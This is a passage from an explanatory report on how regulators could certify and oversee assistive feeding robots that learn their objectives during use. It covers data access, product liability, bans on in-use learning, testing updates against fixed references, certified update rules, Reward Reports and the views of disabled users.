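It is also unclear who could read one. The EU's Data Act gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate, but not to information that a company derives from that data. A diner could therefore probably obtain the answers but perhaps not the weights. The diner might still be able to request the weights from the company under the GDPR, because weights learned from one person are probably personal data.

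Diners should be able to read their own log, ideally as a sentence such as "the arm now approaches faster and closer than in March". A therapist could read it with the diner's permission. The company needs the weights and the event counts but rarely the diner's name. Carer access is harder to settle, because many diners need a carer's help to read anything on a screen, but a carer who has taught the arm to hurry should not be able to delete the record of it.

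### Liability as a backstop

If surveillance fails and someone is hurt, they can sue. The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product without the victim having to prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects it, and the particular needs of the people it is for.

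The Directive's preamble states more directly that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This weakens the defence that the arm was safe when it left the factory and became dangerous in the diner's kitchen. That defence is also unavailable if the defect lies in software that was still under the manufacturer's control, and a company that can send updates to its arms generally keeps that control. A company that sold an arm with no network connection could still try the defence, but the diner's lawyer would reply that the arm was sold with the update rule that later produced the dangerous weights.

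Proving any of this depends on records. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. But a manufacturer that never recorded the weights would have none to disclose, so this rule alone gives it little incentive to keep a log. The Directive partly corrects this. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer can rebut that presumption, and a good log might be its best evidence.

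Claimants have three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is responsible. A log that the company deletes after six months or a year could be gone long before that period ends.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It would cover a diner who choked because the arm had learned to hurry, but someone the arm had rushed through every meal for years without injury would normally have no claim.

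## What other ways of certifying a changing objective have been proposed?

Surveillance and lawsuits address a bad objective only after it has affected someone. Regulators and researchers have proposed four ways to act earlier: ban learning during use, test every update against a fixed reference, certify the update rule instead of the weights, or document the robot's objective. So far, the evidence for these proposals comes from other products and simulations.

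### Ban learning in use

China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) does not let a medical device learn while people are using it. According to Liu and Yu (2026), in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, the manufacturer must lock the algorithm but can still release new versions. The NMPA normally treats a change to the algorithm as major and reviews it. A change that only adds training data is major if it makes a statistically significant difference to performance compared with the last registered version. The manufacturer manages smaller changes through its own quality system.

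Under the rule on training data, a company could avoid review by testing fewer patients, unless the NMPA requires a minimum number. A small test is less likely than a large one to find a significant difference.

A ban is easy to apply to a feeding arm. The arm in the feeding example would keep its factory weights of (1, 1), so tests from before the sale would stay valid and no carer could teach it to hurry. But it would choose approach B for every diner, including those who prefer A. Liu and Yu found limited public data on whether the NMPA's approach as a whole makes AI devices safer.

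People whose condition changes lose the most from a locked arm. In a survey for *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), 12 of 15 responses described a stable level of disability, which suggests that change is less common but not rare. According to the paper, its control method might also suit some people only briefly before they moved to another, such as a joystick. Someone with a progressive illness might need the spoon to come more slowly each year, and a locked arm would not adapt unless somebody changed a setting.

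A simulation in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) gives some idea of how much locking can limit performance. It modelled diagnostic software that a company could retrain as data accumulated. The locked version stayed at 57% sensitivity and 69% specificity, while the retrained versions reached about 95% on both. The simulation started with very little data, so the software had more room to improve than usual.

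Sending every improvement through a full review is slow. Carvalho and colleagues count 53,315 supplements to 1,678 premarket approvals in the United States by the end of 2024, or about 32 per approval, although these figures cover all kinds of devices.

A company could accommodate different preferences on a locked arm by testing, say, five objectives, installing all of them and letting the diner choose one as a setting. This would satisfy many people, but somebody would have to notice when the choice no longer suited the diner, and a diner with unusual preferences might not find a good match.

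### Test each update against a fixed reference

A regulator that permits learning could require each new version to pass a test first. The FDA's change control plans compare each version with the original device as well as the previous one, which keeps small losses in performance from adding up. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

Feng and colleagues showed how this could happen with software. In their simulations, a new version could be up to 5 percentage points worse on sensitivity or specificity, provided it was better on the other. The simulated company kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Each version was acceptable compared with the one before, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

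In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved at first and then alternately declined and recovered. The table gives the average of sensitivity and specificity at the end:

| Approval rule | Proposals that steadily get worse | Proposals that improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 79% | 70% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 72% | 80% |
| Compare with the first version | 78% | 75% |
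| Compare with every approved version | 78% | 80% |

Comparing each new version only with the last one let quality decline, and comparing it only with the first let the software lose earlier improvements. The rule that handled both problems well required a new version to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version. It also limited the expected number of bad approvals over a period, because a company that runs enough tests will eventually pass one by luck.

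These guarantees assume that patients and their data stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues simulated conditions in which the better version kept changing, the strict rule ended at 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. A diner's preferences may change in the same way. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), treats this result as a reason to develop new methods. Feng and colleagues also suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

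AEGIS, the monitoring system from Afdideh and colleagues, turns comparisons like these into a working procedure. It keeps a "golden" set of cases that never changes and never trains the software. After each retraining, it makes one of four decisions:

- It rejects the new version if performance is below a safety floor.
- It asks for clinical review if performance is only just above the floor, or noticeably worse than the original version's.
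- It gives conditional approval, with extra monitoring, if the incoming data have shifted somewhat.
- It approves the version if none of these problems arises.

AEGIS has a separate alarm for the version already in use, so it can approve a new version and raise an alarm about the old one at the same time. When both happen, there is reason to install the new version sooner.

Afdideh and colleagues tried AEGIS on software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. AEGIS approved the original software and five updates trained on data from one hospital. The researchers then created harder conditions. Data from a second hospital led to conditional approval. Another update lowered sensitivity from the original 72.3% to 70.2%, which was still above the safety floor, and AEGIS flagged it for clinical review. Corrupted data cut sensitivity to 42.8%, and AEGIS rejected the update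 and raised an alarm. A safety floor alone would have caught only the corrupted update. But the researchers had designed these conditions to produce particular decisions, so the results mainly confirm that the logic works as intended.

The brain tumour test used real differences between groups of patients. The software outlined tumours on scans, and its score, from 0 to 1, measured the overlap with an expert's outline. Each update had to score at least 0.676 and match the last released version. AEGIS approved five of the 12 updates, and the score rose to 0.742. It rejected the last five, which scored between 0.698 and 0.723.

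A slightly looser rule would have made bio-creep possible. If AEGIS had allowed a drop of just over 0.019 from the last release, it would have approved those five updates one after another, and the score would have fallen to 0.698 without reaching the safety floor.

AEGIS has a more serious limitation for learned objectives. Its drift score detects changes in the inputs, such as patients' vital signs, but cannot directly detect concept drift, in which the right answer changes while the inputs look the same. For example, a diner's face, chair and plate look the same after the diner's preference changes from the fast approach to the slow one. If the golden set consisted of that diner's answers from January, AEGIS would count a correct update in June as a decline and might reject it. The company could replace the old answers, but then the reference would no longer be fixed and bio-creep could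 return.

A fixed reference is better for safety. The company could run each new set of weights through the same 500 simulated meals and measure how close the spoon came to the face and how hard it pressed.

### Certify the update rule and its range

A regulator could treat a robot as the FDA treated the iLet, by certifying the update rule and the range of weights it may reach. Tests of that range must anticipate the robot's surroundings. He and Dragan acknowledge that their search for bad cases works best when the scenes available during development include everything the robot will encounter later.

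Another option is an update rule that tests its own results. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes a family of these, called Seldonian algorithms. Someone specifies a limit on unwanted behaviour and a small probability, δ, of exceeding it. The algorithm must then satisfy:

P(unwanted behaviour stays within the limit) ≥ 1 − δ

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies this to learning from people's preferences. The method uses one part of the data to choose a candidate and the rest to calculate how unsafe that candidate could plausibly be. If the result is over the limit, or there is too little data to tell, the method returns "No Solution Found". A feeding arm built this way could then keep its old weights.

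The guarantee requires a lot of data if the arm learns often. Suppose the limit is coughing at 5% of meals and δ is 5%. Even if the diner never coughs, the test needs 59 meals. δ applies to each update separately, so if the arm updates every week and each update carries the full 5% risk, there is a 93% chance that at least one update in a year will exceed the limit. To keep the risk for the whole year at 5%, the company could divide δ by 52. Each test would then need 136 meals without a cough, which would take one diner more than six weeks.

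A simulator could run those meals in minutes, but it can't realistically simulate a diner's coughing unless a programmer has worked out what causes it. Simulation is therefore much better for testing limits on force and distance.

The guarantee also assumes that the test data resemble later use and that the limit measures the harm that matters. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes an extension that remains valid when the mix of people changes. It also points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own result but cannot regulate one trained by another company's algorithm. A robot maker that bought a ready-made learner therefore could not simply add this guarantee afterwards.

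An arm could meet every such limit and still have the wrong objective. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) studies how to find a short test of whether a robot's choices are good enough according to a person's own reward function. In the feeding example, it is enough to ask whether the diner prefers A or B, and whether they prefer A or C. If both answers match the arm's rankings, the arm's top choice is also the diner's.

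This check would be practical for a therapist to repeat every few months. However, the method works most efficiently if the robot always chooses the highest-scoring option. It also treats the person's reward function as the truth, so answers distorted by a weak hand or a carer could still lead to a wrong result.

### Document the objective and its revisions

Documentation lets other people see and challenge the robot's objective, but it does not guarantee how the robot will behave. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposed that designers write a document called a Reward Report before releasing a system that learns from rewards. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) developed this into a document that designers keep updating after release.

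A Reward Report has six sections, which cover basic details of the system, what it optimises and why, who it affects, how it works, how the designers evaluated it, and how they will maintain it. The maintenance section includes a changelog that records each revision and the reason for it. The designers also list events that should prompt a new review, such as a measurement crossing a safety threshold. They can give a group of affected people the power to demand an audit.

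For a feeding arm, the most useful entry might be the "oversight metrics", where the designers list measurements they monitor but deliberately leave out of the reward, and explain why. Coughing is a good candidate. The report would also have to list known failures in similar systems and explain how the designers avoided them.

The evidence so far consists of worked examples. Gilbert and colleagues corresponded with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot intended to improve through its users' feedback, and prepared a report on it. Doing so raised sensible questions, such as which outputs would make Meta take the chatbot offline and who could veto its operation. They also wrote reports on game-playing, film recommendation and traffic control systems. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) later adopted the format so that designers can keep assessing a system in public, using comments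 from its users. Neither work measures whether the reports prevent harm.

The main objection is that a company can describe a bad objective accurately and still sell the product. Designers also write the changelog, but a feeding arm's weights change whenever the diner answers a question. A company with 2,000 arms could write one report on the update rule but would need a separate log for each arm. An inspector could then check whether the arms were learning as predicted in the report.

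### Regulators' trials and shared principles

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is exploring some of these questions in a sandbox called the AI Airlock, where it works with developers on their products. The second phase ran from April 2025 to spring 2026. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) reports that this phase had 51 applicants and that the chosen products included note-taking software and tools for detecting cancer and rare eye disease. According to the NHS's *Building on the spirit of exploration*, one aim was to work out what counts as a "significant change" to a product, including changes that occur through adaptive learning.

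MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* states that its findings are not formal guidance. But the NHS expects forthcoming UK rules to include predetermined change control plans like the FDA's. There seems to be demand for reform, as people consulted in the UK said that the current framework suits static devices better than adaptive ones, according to evidence summarised by Patient Safety Learning.

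The FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada published five guiding principles for change control plans in 2023. IMDRF cites them in its August 2026 document, which also has five principles. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent to users, and managed throughout the product's life. IMDRF wants the pass marks for each change to be "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful".

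These principles mostly support testing each update, though the requirement for boundaries also fits a certified range. They are harder to apply to comfort, which has no independent reference standard.

### Who do disabled people think should be in control?

How a robot is certified can determine who controls its objective, as well as how safe the robot is. The manufacturer sets the objective if learning is banned, and whoever chooses the reference has the final say if a fixed reference is used.

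Studies with disabled people suggest that many would want a larger role. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), people with limited arm movement rated how much automation they wanted, from 0 (none) to 10 (a fully autonomous robot). The most common answer was 5. Nobody favoured the highest levels, because they valued their independence from technical devices, but they agreed that some automation would be helpful or even essential. In *Beyond Omakase* (2025), all the blind participants wanted to be able to intervene and give commands to a robot guiding them, and one said that "people should be the ones in control".

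These studies asked who should direct a robot from moment to moment, not who should set its reward weights. Someone who likes to steer might be glad for the software to learn their preferred speed, or might dislike it changing without their permission. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) calls for more research with physically disabled people on how a robot's autonomy affects their sense of control.

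In the meantime, a certified update rule could include the user's consent. The arm could demonstrate a proposed change and wait for the diner to accept it. Asking for consent after every answer would be tiring, especially for people like the participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues. A monthly summary of changes might be a reasonable compromise. The diner should also be able to refuse an update that a carer or therapist requests, unless the old weights have become dangerous.

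### How the approaches handle a wrong objective

The entries below are judgements based on how each approach works, because the evidence does not yet include trials on assistive robots that learn their objectives.

| What goes wrong | Ban learning in use | Test against a fixed reference | Certify the rule and range | Document the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The objective fails only in new situations | Testers can study one objective closely, but may miss the situation | Works if the reference includes the situation | Limits the harm if the tests cover the situation | Records which situations the designers considered |
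| The robot credits the wrong feature | Prevents new errors at home, but not errors made at the factory | Works if the reference separates the two features | Catches only behaviour that breaks a limit | Can warn about similar failures elsewhere |
| The robot mistakes a limitation for a wish | Prevents it, because the robot does not learn from the user | Fails if the same limitation affected the reference answers | Fails if the behaviour is within the limits | Helps if the log shows how the user gave each answer |
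| The robot learns a carer's wishes | Prevents it, though the carer may still choose the settings | Fails if the carer also supplied the reference answers | Fails unless the rule restricts who can teach | Can show who taught the robot |
| Comfort now harms health later | Stops the robot learning to overhelp, but also stops it adapting to recovery | Works if the reference includes long-term health | A cap on assistance helps, but the right cap changes | Can require monitoring of health outside the reward |
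| The robot changes what the user wants | Removes the learning loop, though a fixed robot can still change habits | May reject the new preference without identifying its cause | Does not detect it | Provides a dated history, but not the cause |
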